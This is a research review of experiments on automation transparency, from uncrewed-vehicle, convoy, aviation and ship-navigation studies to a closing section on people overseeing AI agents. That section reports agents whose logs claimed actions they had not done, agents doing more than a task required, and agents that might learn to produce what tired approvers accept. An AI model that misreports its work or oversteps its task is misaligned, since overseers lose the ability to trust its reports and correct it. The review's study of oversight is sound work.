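An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter found that pilots using an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft were less likely to follow its wrong advice when they were shown its confidence. The aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so pilots could do well by rejecting all such advice, and some did. Advice that is right 60% of the time still has to be checked, and a confidence label doesn't make checking easier. *Transparent systems, opaque results* also reports no benefit from showing confidence estimates beside an aid's recommendations.

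Confidence information may be more useful to someone who can't check every recommendation. The students had time to check them all, so they had little need for help choosing which ones to check. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points out that graded alarms, which indicate how likely a problem is, did improve performance in experiments where people also had another task.

### Other vehicle studies

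Two earlier studies of uncrewed vehicles, by Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Stowers and colleagues (2020), also found that people used an aid more accurately when it was more transparent, without an increase in decision time or workload. Chen, who led the work on the three-level model of transparency, co-authored both. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, these studies also included information about uncertainty in the surroundings, such as uncertainty about how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. This information can help people accept correct advice.

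Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found the opposite effect on accuracy. Greater transparency made people more inclined to agree with the aid, less likely to reject its wrong advice and worse at telling good advice from bad. In the 2024 experiment, people also became more inclined to agree, but better discrimination offset this. The 2021 result shows that a display can make advice more persuasive without making it easier to check.

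Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments with the Western Australian task, including their own two. On average, high transparency helped people accept correct advice, made them faster and lowered their workload, but it did not reliably help them reject wrong advice. The pattern is well established for this task, but the evidence comes from one research group, and most participants were students.

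### Ship navigators

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 professional ship navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and running aground. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. The four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The displays came from a longer project, described in *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, in which researchers had observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they use.

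Greater transparency improved situation awareness without raising workload, but navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display showed its reasoning. Complex traffic lowered awareness and raised workload, but transparency offset its effect on comprehension, so navigators understood the system's reasoning well even in difficult traffic.

This is the most direct evidence from these experiments that transparency raises awareness, since the 2024 vehicle experiment did not measure awareness. But part of the improvement was in the navigators' knowledge of the system's reasoning, and a display that shows the reasoning makes questions about it easier to answer. The result doesn't establish that the navigators would have noticed a ship the system had missed.

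The extra time matters at sea, where a navigator may have to act before finishing the explanation. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in applying transparency where time is critical. The students, by contrast, decided faster with more transparency. They were judging a recommendation and could stop reading once they had decided, while the navigators had to understand what the system was doing. People who only have to choose may avoid the extra reading time that understanding requires.

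### Reliable aids and risky decisions

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested how an aid's reliability changes the effect of transparency. Each of the 193 participants used an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Some saw only the aid's final score for each vehicle (medium transparency). Others also saw the conditions it had counted and how much each changed the score (high transparency).

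With medium transparency, people did worse at accepting correct advice from the less reliable aid than from the more reliable one. With high transparency, this difference disappeared. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevented disuse. However, they counted an acceptance only if the person also judged correctly whether the aid's calculations were accurate. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better judgements about the calculations rather than a greater willingness to take good advice.

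Transparency did not prevent misuse of the more reliable aid. People with high transparency rejected 65% of its wrong advice, and people with medium transparency rejected 67%. With the less reliable aid, people with high transparency rejected 76% of the wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the explanations less closely when the aid was usually right.

That fits the prediction that explanations help people less in catching errors when an aid is reliable. The prediction concerned operators with other work, and these people had none, so the result goes somewhat further. The evidence is weak, though, because the effect of reliability on rejecting wrong advice did not differ significantly between the two levels of transparency. The 90% reliable aid also gave inaccurate information on only about 12 of the 120 missions, and not every inaccuracy led to wrong advice, so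 each person had few chances to reject it. Eye tracking would show more directly whether people had stopped reading.

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* measures checking more directly. Participants could verify the aid's advice with a calculator, but lost money each time they used it. They also stood to lose more on some missions than on others. When the stakes were higher, they checked more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload.

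With the more transparent aid, people used the calculator less and their accuracy did not change, which saves money when each check costs money. High stakes did not slow their decisions as they had with the less transparent aid, but their workload was no lower. The effect of the stakes also suggests that people can reject more wrong advice when they have a reason to.

Telling operators to be careful seems to do less. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust in the aid was inappropriate received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. This did not make them more accurate, with or without high transparency. They may have ignored the feedback, or checked and still missed the errors. If they did check, laziness is a poor explanation for why they accepted wrong advice.

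### Partial explanations

*Deciphering automation transparency* separated the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. 142 students worked with no added information, medium information or high information. The medium and high levels corresponded to medium and high transparency in the 2023 study. Each student did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without.

Recommendations raised accuracy from 85% to 89%. The added information improved accuracy only when it came with a recommendation, although the difference between its effects with and without one was not statistically significant. It had more striking effects on time and workload.

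| | No added information | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to make a correct decision | 14.2 seconds | 19.9 seconds | 15.7 seconds |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |

The medium display showed less information than the high display but took longer to use. It gave final scores without the steps, so a student who wanted to check a score had to work it out and compare the result. The high display showed the steps, which the student could check against the map one by one. This is good evidence that the amount of information on a display is a poor guide to the load it creates. When an explanation gives only the conclusion, people may have to make an extra inference, which added detail can remove.

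The table also affects how to interpret the 2023 study, in which people took 13.5 seconds to make correct decisions with high transparency and 18.0 seconds with medium transparency. Students were no faster with high information than with no added information, so much of that difference may have come from the awkwardness of the medium display.

Part of the extra time may have come from an additional task. After each choice, students with medium or high information also had to say whether the information was accurate, which students without it did not have to do. People who know they will have to judge a calculation's accuracy probably examine it more closely, so the experiment may overstate how much the information alone slowed them. The additional task can't explain why medium information took longer than high information, because both groups had to do it.

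### Time pressure and attention control

Tatasciore and Loft tested the prediction about time pressure in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, giving participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each mission. The shorter limit lowered accuracy and raised workload. High transparency improved accuracy but did not protect participants from the effects of time pressure.

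The 12-second limit probably did constrain decisions. In the 2024 experiment, students who had 25 seconds took about 11 seconds on average to reach a correct decision, so the shorter deadline would have limited many of their decisions. The result therefore counts against the idea that a brief explanation becomes more useful under time pressure. It is less clear whether the explanation became less useful, as the prediction requires, because transparency would also have failed to offset the pressure if its benefit had stayed the same.

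The result for attention was closer to what the resource account predicts. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* compared no, medium and high transparency, and only people with better attention control became more accurate with transparency. The others may have struggled to find the relevant parts of the display and compare them with the map.

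This is compatible with the lower workload ratings in the 2024 experiment. A display may reduce workload for people who know how to use it and still overload those who don't. People with weaker attention control may also have found the task easier because they stopped trying to use the explanation and followed the recommendation. Measuring workload separately for people with stronger and weaker attention control would help distinguish these possibilities.

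The finding needs to be replicated with other people. Researchers did not assign attention control at random, and it may correlate with motivation or general ability. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* shares its four authors and three levels of information with *Deciphering automation transparency*, whose students also took a test of attention control that the article does not report. The two papers may describe the same people, so it is unclear how much independent evidence they provide.

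### Letting the operator choose

Tatasciore and colleagues ran two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, to test letting operators choose an aid's level of transparency. The aid was right 80% of the time. Each student did 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high transparency and 50 with a choice between the two.

Students chose high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it was free and added no waiting time. They differed greatly in how often they chose it. In the second experiment, 24% never chose it and 14% chose it every time. In the first experiment, students previewed each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty before choosing. The average rating was 5.5 out of 10 for missions on which they then chose high transparency and 3.9 for the others.

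They therefore seem to have weighed the effort of reading against how much help they needed. But they did not choose high transparency significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money, as they should have if they were also weighing the consequences. People in the decision-risk study did check more when the stakes were higher. Perhaps the students thought that the calculator, unlike the graphs, would settle whether the advice was right.

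Students were no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice when they had the choice than when the display was fixed. In the first experiment they also reported a higher workload when they had to choose, even though they completed half as many missions in that block as in the one with fixed displays. There was no reliable increase in the second experiment, where students could ask for more information at any point during a mission and so did not have to choose before seeing the advice.

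This is weaker evidence against giving operators the choice than it may seem, because fixed high transparency didn't clearly improve overall discrimination in these experiments either. Lack of practice may be part of the reason. In the second experiment, students discriminated equally well with every display in their first 50 missions, but by their last 50, those with fixed high transparency did better than those with fixed low transparency. People may need many missions to learn where to look in an explanation and what a missing symbol means, and until then they can't judge well when an explanation is worth opening. A fairer test would let them practise with the full display before giving them the choice.

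## Transparency experiments with several tasks or full simulators

The students who chose between two uncrewed vehicles could read an explanation without neglecting another task. Researchers working for the US Army have instead tested transparency on people doing several tasks at once. Some participants guided a convoy using advice from an agent while searching for threats. Others were pilots who did four tasks while an automated system either offered to take tasks over or did so without permission.

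### A convoy with advice from RoboLeader

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested how much of its reasoning the agent RoboLeader should show. In their first experiment, 60 people aged 18 to 32 each supervised three vehicles travelling through a simulated town. Icons on a map marked possible dangers on the route, such as fog, and messages from a commander told participants whether the dangers were real or had cleared.

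In each of three half-hour missions, RoboLeader suggested a detour six times and was wrong twice. To recognise a wrong suggestion, participants had to connect it with a message from the commander. Messages arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were meant for other units. Participants also watched camera views for hostile people and answered questions about the situation.

Wright and colleagues divided people into three groups of 20. RoboLeader gave one group no reasons for its suggestions. It gave another group a reason, such as dense fog, and the third group both the reason and the number of hours since the report had come in.

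| | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (out of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct suggestions rejected (out of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Trust rating (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Threats found | 44.5 | 45.1 | 44.8 |
| False alarms in the search | 20.8 | 16.4 | 17.3 |

People who got a reason accepted 19% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 54% for people who got none. They did not reject significantly more of the correct ones, so they were better at judging the advice, not just more suspicious of it. People who got no reason could still tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they accepted 93% of the correct suggestions, although Wright and colleagues describe them as doing no better than chance with wrong ones.

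This benefit is much larger than the one in the 2024 vehicle experiment, where transparency hardly affected how much wrong advice students rejected. Much of the difference probably comes from how users had to check the advice. A RoboLeader user who read that fog was the reason for a detour, and remembered that the fog had cleared, could reject the detour at once. The students had to compare several symbols and numbers with a map and notice what was missing.

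### Why the age of a report made things worse

Adding the age of the report removed most of the benefit. People accepted 44% of the wrong suggestions, significantly more than those who got only the reason. Wright and colleagues had predicted this because they expected the extra information to overload people.

The workload ratings do not fit the overload explanation well. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw the age of the report rated time pressure (46 against 62 out of 100) and frustration (34 against 49) lower than people who saw only the reason. These two differences are significant only without correction for multiple comparisons, but overload should have raised both ratings.

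Wright and colleagues also suggest that the report's age made the information ambiguous, which fits better. The commander's messages had already shown whether the fog had cleared, but participants may have felt that judging the report's age was a sufficient check. That would explain why this group felt less hurried, trusted the agent more and made more mistakes. Researchers could test this by checking whether people accepted more of the wrong suggestions when the report was recent.

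The awareness scores followed a different pattern from the decisions. People who saw the age of the report knew more about the convoy's surroundings than people who saw only the reason. Scores for projecting what would happen next tended to rise with each addition to the display, while comprehension scores did not differ significantly. The group that knew most about its surroundings accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the group that saw only the reason. The questions about surroundings covered people and objects in the town, so someone could answer them well without remembering that the fog had cleared.

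### What happened to the search for threats

People who got reasons found as many threats as people who got none and raised fewer false alarms. Eye measurements from 36 of the participants showed no sign of extra mental effort. Reading reasons and searching camera views both need focal vision, so multiple resource theory predicts some interference between them.

The two tasks had little chance to interfere with each other in this experiment, because the simulation stopped when a participant acknowledged a suggestion and resumed only after they accepted or rejected it. Participants could read the reason and think about it without missing a threat. They still had to take in the commander's messages while the mission was running, so other work could affect their decisions. The experiment is good evidence that reasons help busy people use what they have already learned, but it provides almost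 no evidence about how much reading the reasons interferes with other tasks.

The groups were also small for detecting a drop in the number of threats found when a reason was added. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding a reason runs from about seven fewer threats found to eight more. Seven fewer would be a drop of about 15% from the number people found without reasons.

### Reasons matter less when the map shows more

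In the second experiment, the map also had icons for possible dangers on the detour, and RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on how often people accepted wrong advice. Adding the age of the report was again associated with poorer performance, and also with faster decisions.

The reasons may have helped in the first experiment because the map showed icons on only one route, so people had no independent way to compare it with the detour. When the map showed dangers on both routes, they could judge a suggestion without knowing why RoboLeader had made it. If so, the value of an explanation depends on what else the operator can see, and a designer could sometimes get the same benefit from a better map.

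Differences between people also mattered more in the second experiment. In the first, people who were better at mentally rotating objects found more threats, and people who were worse at orienting themselves reported a higher workload. Wright and colleagues think that when operators already have plenty of information, such abilities may affect performance more than access to reasons does. Comparing the two experiments gives only moderate support for these conclusions, because the two groups might have differed in other ways.

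### Pilots and a system that takes over tasks

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested transparency in a system that moved tasks between the pilot and the computer. Their participants were 24 qualified US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. Each did four ten-minute sessions of a computer exercise with four tasks running together:

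- pressing a button within five seconds when a light came on
- retuning a radio when a call used their own callsign
- holding a drifting circle on a target with a joystick
- pumping fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level

The computer could do any of these tasks to a standard of about 80 to 85 out of 100. A model estimated how much the current tasks interfered with each other and produced a workload score. When the score rose above an upper limit, the system picked the task whose removal would help most. When it fell below a lower limit, the system picked a task for the pilot to take back.

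In two of the sessions, the system made these changes itself, which Vogl and colleagues call forced handoff. In the other two, which they call voluntary handoff, the system only changed the colour of a switch to suggest the change, and the pilot decided whether to make it. Each type of handoff occurred once with an opaque display, which had only the switches, and once with a transparent display, which added a panel with a graph of the pilot's estimated workload and the limits at which the system would act.

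Vogl and colleagues expected the panel to lower workload, because pilots who could see what the system was responding to would spend less effort wondering what it would do. They also recognised that the panel would give pilots one more thing to look at. Voluntary handoff has a similar drawback, since the operator has to make a decision about every suggestion.

### Conflicting results in the aviator study

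Vogl and colleagues report in their summary that the panel raised workload and worsened system monitoring (the task with the lights), while opaque displays improved comprehension and projection. They give the display's effect size as 0.35 for workload and 0.29 for awareness. As in the remote assistance experiment, these are shares of the remaining variation, and both are large. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoff as the default for Army aircraft.

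Most of the average scores in the same document show the opposite. Higher values are better in every row of this table except the last.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System monitoring (0 to 100) | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
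| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Only two workload measures, system monitoring and multitasking efficiency, differed significantly between the displays, and pilots did better on both with the transparent one. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, confirm that a higher monitoring score means a faster response. By their formula, the average gap of 2.3 points corresponds to about a tenth of a second. Projection was also much better with the transparent display. Only comprehension was better with the opaque one.

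A sign error may explain the contradiction. Before the workload analysis, the researchers reversed the performance scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload. An efficiency of 0.62, for example, became −0.62. They then looked for the weighted combination of measures that best separated the two displays. The opaque sessions scored higher on this combination, which gave positive weights to the reversed efficiency and monitoring scores. Because the scores were reversed, this means pilots performed worse with the opaque display, but the researchers interpreted it as better performance.

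The researchers seem to have made a similar mistake with awareness. They concluded that opaque displays had improved projection, but the opaque sessions scored higher on a combined awareness measure that gave projection a negative weight, which implies lower projection.

The claim that opaque displays improved both comprehension and projection conflicts with the table of averages, where comprehension was higher with the opaque display but projection was higher with the transparent one. Mislabelled columns could not explain this, because swapping the labels would make the projection result fit the claim but the comprehension result contradict it.

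The effect size of 0.35 does not show the direction of the difference either. To get it, the researchers reduced ten workload measures to seven components, but the degrees of freedom they report (1 and 23) fit a test of one combined score. The sign of a component is arbitrary in this kind of analysis, so a higher combined score need not mean more workload. The test is evidence that the displays differed, but the individual measures are better evidence of how they differed.

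Pilots' self-rated workload averaged 61.4 with the opaque display and 61.0 with the transparent one, and the ratings they gave every 30 seconds during the task did not differ significantly. The study therefore gives no good evidence that transparency raised workload, but it doesn't show that transparency lowered it either, since people can perform better by working harder.

### How far to trust the aviator scores

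The display accounted for 92% of the remaining variation in multitasking efficiency, a suspiciously large share because effects of this size are rare in research on people. Vogl and colleagues do not explain how they calculated efficiency, so their formula may reflect something about the transparent sessions other than how well the pilots coped.

The projection scores may not be comparable across sessions. With the opaque display and forced handoff, the average was 0.21 and the standard deviation was 0.41, which is what we would get if five of the 24 pilots scored 1 and the rest scored 0. The standard deviations in the other three sessions were only 0.14 to 0.24, so most pilots there must have got partial scores. The researchers may have asked a single right-or-wrong question in that session and questions with graded answers in the others. If so, the difference in projection may come largely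 from the questions.

The content of the questions also matters. One projection question was how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating. A pilot could answer that well without knowing what the automation was about to do.

The drop in comprehension is the clearest sign that the panel had a drawback. Average comprehension fell from 0.70 to 0.57 with forced handoff, but only from 0.85 to 0.82 with voluntary handoff. One comprehension question was about which tasks the computer had recently done. The switches that showed this were at the lower left of the screen and the panel was on the right, so a pilot studying the graph could have missed a switch changing by itself. A pilot who had moved the switch would probably remember doing so.

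Voluntary handoff improved comprehension with both displays, from 0.64 to 0.84 on average. This is the best-supported finding about awareness in the study, and it agrees with earlier evidence that people understand more when they take part in a decision. Perception fell from 0.64 to 0.56, possibly because deciding whether to accept each suggestion took some attention away from the displays.

The panel in the transparent condition gave pilots more information, but also some control over how the system made its decisions. Any benefit could have come from this control, and any drawback from the effort of using it. A panel that pilots could read but not adjust would have been a cleaner test of transparency.

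The panel explained when the system would take over a task, but not how well it was doing the task. RoboLeader's reasons, by contrast, helped people judge whether its advice was right. Vogl and colleagues also did not report how often pilots noticed the automation's errors. They treated less time spent looking at automated tasks as a sign of trust, and pilots did look less with voluntary handoff, at least for the fuel task. But the automation was deliberately imperfect, so looking at it less could equally have been complacency.

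Twenty-four pilots is a reasonable sample when each one works in every condition, and the researchers varied the order of the sessions. But ten minutes is a short time to learn when a new panel is worth reading. The pilots were experts at flying but fairly new to this exercise, which had no motion and no danger. Vogl and colleagues accept that they need to test their conclusions in better simulators and in aircraft.

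### Why reviews reach different conclusions

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir's review found promising effects of transparency on awareness and performance, without a rise in workload, when people supervised an agent or responded to its proposals. Rajabiyazdi's average of ten studies was inconclusive. These findings are compatible because a review can report that many experiments found a benefit, while an average over a few very different experiments may be too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

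Suppose that transparency improves performance by 0.3 standard deviations on average, but that the true effect varies between kinds of task with a standard deviation of 0.5. If ten studies each have a standard error of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about −0.06 to 0.66. The ten studies would be inconclusive even though transparency helped considerably in many of the tasks. These figures are invented, but the large difference between the results of RoboLeader and the vehicle experiment suggests that effects do vary widely.

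Reviewers also have to choose which conditions to compare, and the choice can matter a lot. In the RoboLeader experiment, adding a reason reduced the number of wrong suggestions people accepted by 1.14 standard deviations, but adding both a reason and the age of the report reduced it by only 0.26. A reviewer who compares only the least and most transparent displays would record a small benefit that could easily be due to chance, and would miss the large benefit of adding a reason alone.

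A reviewer would record that transparency made monitoring worse in the aviator study if they relied on its summary, but better if they used the average scores.

Reviews also group different kinds of automation together when they assess transparency. In *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2021), Skraaning and Jamieson described three studies with licensed crews in a nuclear plant simulator. Displays of component-level automation, such as the controllers for individual pieces of equipment, had different effects from displays about an automated agent, so an average over both would be a poor estimate of either effect. The difference may arise because crews already have to understand a controller's state as part of the plant, while an agent's plans and reasons are additional information to follow.

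### A test that varies the other work

The vehicle and Army experiments differed not only in the number of tasks but also in their participants, the automation's reliability, the meaning of transparency and the measures of success. Comparing them therefore cannot isolate the effect of the number of tasks. RoboLeader's reasons helped people reject wrong advice more than the vehicle graphs did, although RoboLeader's users had more to do. This does not show that extra work makes explanations more useful.

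Neither Army group varied transparency and the amount of other work in the same experiment. The time-pressure experiment with the vehicle task came closer, because it varied both transparency and deadlines. But a short deadline limits the time for a single task without giving people a reason to look elsewhere, as a second task does.

A small change to the RoboLeader experiment would directly test whether reading reasons takes attention away from the search. Researchers could pause the simulation during decisions in half of the sessions and let it run in the other half, with and without reasons in each case. If reading does take attention away, people should find fewer threats when they get reasons, but only while the simulation keeps running. If people cope by skipping the reasons, they should find as many threats as before but accept more of the wrong suggestions.

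Such a test needs many participants because it measures a difference between two differences. In the original experiment, the number of threats found had a standard deviation of about 11 between people. Suppose that reasons reduce the number of threats people find by five more when the simulation runs than when it stops. With different people in each of the four conditions, researchers would need about 650 participants for an 80% chance of detecting this. They would probably need far fewer if the same people worked in all four conditions, as the aviators did, because each person could then be compared with themselves.

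## People overseeing AI agents while doing their own work

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out over many steps, for example by searching the web, running programs or changing files. An agent chooses its own steps, so its user can't know in advance exactly what they will have to monitor. The system that moved work between the Army pilots and the computer, by contrast, could take over only four fixed tasks.

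### What stays the same and what changes

An agent can automate four stages of a task to a high degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing actions and carrying them out. This leaves the user mainly monitoring, as with an autopilot. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a user who pursues her own goal while also approving the agent's actions, following its plan and judging its output. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys museum tickets for the wrong day. The user can prevent the mistake by refusing the payment, but only if she notices the date.

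Pilots know where the altimeter is and roughly how often to look at it, but an AI agent's trace, the record of its steps and stated reasons, is often a long text in which the one line that matters could be anywhere. The trace can also be wrong. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent's log listed three items as added to a shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held only two. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that users must either rely on an agent's report, which may be inaccurate, or inspect the trace themselves.

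Pilots can't pause a descent, but users of agents can often let the agent finish and check its work later. Catching an error late then mostly means lost time, unless the agent has already deleted a file or sent a payment.

Multiple resource theory predicts a good deal of interference between reading an agent's trace and reading email or writing a report, as it did for raw text and written messages. But the user can usually put one task off, so the interference may lead to late or skipped checks rather than slow reading.

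### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires. Agents produce plans, reasons and results faster than people can read them. To judge one request for approval properly, a user has to remember the goal, the earlier steps and the current state of the work, and predict what the action could lead to. Users can't keep this up, so they approve by habit. They also get less practice at the work itself and become worse at judging it. If developers then train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever tired people accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

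This is a position paper without new data, and its support comes from other research.

| Claim | Main support | What would test it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Users stop paying attention to what they approve | Accounts of "approval fatigue" from users and toolmakers | An experiment that varies the number of requests and includes some harmful ones |
| Following an agent overloads working memory | Research on human cognition and on developers | Measures of memory load or awareness during the work |
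| Using AI weakens the skills that oversight needs | Studies of AI use, including one that found lower brain connectivity in people writing essays with it | A study that follows the same overseers for months |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Research on chatbots that agree with users too readily | A comparison of agents trained on careful and careless approvals |

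Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This difference is a good reason not to assume that adaptation will be easy, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt. On Endsley's account, experts should also need less working memory to follow an agent on familiar tasks.

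### Approving actions one at a time

"YOLO mode" is a setting that lets an AI agent act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), named after this setting, finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request contained too little information for them to decide; some reports involved both problems. Like the accident reviews, these reports leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

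Automatic approval can be a reasonable choice by the standard that Moray and Inagaki applied to monitoring. If an agent made 200 requests in a session and each took 15 seconds to read and judge (invented figures), checking them all would take 50 minutes. Checking would also achieve little if the requests were uninformative. For example, a user who reads a short command that runs a script learns nothing about what the script does.

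*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in current products show only a raw command on one line. Some tools instead ask the user to approve a whole plan, which interrupts the user less, but the agent may later depart from the plan. Permission is also a poor test of whether an agent is doing what the user wants. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required. The article suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving, so researchers can't treat it as a measure of trust.

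### What developers leave unread

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the results, but they rarely monitored it while it worked. Most never chose to look at its reasoning. When they noticed trouble during a run, it was often from indirect signs, such as the agent taking unusually long.

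Most of the discussion was about reviewing finished work, for which the developers used four shortcuts:

- treating the agreed plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done
- treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the changes and the agent's summary of them
- trusting the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves

The developers checked agents' work more closely when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. Checking was laborious. The developers found code harder to understand when they had not written it, and after each correction they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

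These accounts fit both passive processing and a sensible rationing of effort. They don't show how many errors the developers missed by taking shortcuts. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues think the small tasks may be why the developers saw little need for live monitoring, so people who delegate longer tasks may behave differently.

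### Faults that pass the checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people miss an agent's errors. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the required checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a fault that the checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent before submitting their work.

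The researchers measured oversight by asking participants to rate their confidence and how thoroughly they had checked, recording their actions in logs and video, and examining the final code to see whether they had fixed the fault. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results (39%). The success rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the overall rate depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose.

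| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general further checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked a relevant risk, but not the one behind the fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

In one task the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the fault, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. In 34 of the 43 misses, participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, though they could also have found it by reading the code.

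Participants gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the fault. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.30 when they fixed the fault and 4.12 when they did not. The difference was probably small because a passing test looks the same whether the code is right or the test is too weak to reveal the fault. Ratings of thoroughness differed more, averaging 4.14 for the faults participants fixed and 3.49 for the ones they missed. Participants seem to have had some idea how hard they had looked, even though they could not tell whether they had looked in the right place.

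After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. Their success rate with silent faults then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were more often relevant and they recognised more faults. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. People at work may get no such feedback about a fault they have missed.

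An obvious failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This fits the earlier evidence that people check less when automation seems to be working. However, only six people had the intervening task. The counts also add up to 13 of 35, while the article's overall rate of 40% for the same tasks implies 14.

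### Whether traces help people find errors

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways to summarise the trace of an agent that searches the web to answer questions. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary built around the task's specification. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This resembles the vehicle experiments, in which an explanation could make bad advice look well supported.

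The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. Even so, faster checking and greater confidence are poor substitutes for measuring how many errors people catch.

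Results for language models that only answer questions are similar. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's output, even when its reasoning was flawed. They could also accept reasoning with a missing step because the step seemed too obvious to state. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), many people diagnosing errors found long reasoning traces repetitive and hard to follow, and some searched the web instead. This suggests that a trace meant to help people check a model's output can give them more to read without removing the need to check it themselves.

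### Monitoring as signal detection

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a search for signs of trouble. Relevant information must be available, and overseers must notice it and interpret it correctly. They then need the authority, the skill and a workable way to intervene. The researchers turned this framework into a template for planning oversight and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that responsibility could fall between two overseers. The exercise shows that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but not whether overseers who use it catch more errors.

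The framework helps explain the misses in the coding study, but the participants' task differed from a pilot's. A pilot usually has to notice a sign of trouble that an instrument already shows, whereas the participants often had to choose a test that would reveal the fault. If a test gives the same result for faulty and correct code, it can't help anyone tell them apart, and a more suspicious person would only reject more of both. Asking users to be careful should therefore help only if it leads them to better evidence.

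A full signal detection analysis would also need to count false alarms, which here means how often people reject or needlessly change correct work.

### Resources, expertise or evidence

Competing work can't be the main cause of the misses in the coding study, because participants did one task at a time and had no other job. Checking the code could still have overloaded them, since they had to compare several requirements with code they had not written. They may also have chosen to save effort. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth more checking. Rewarding participants for finding faults would help separate these explanations.

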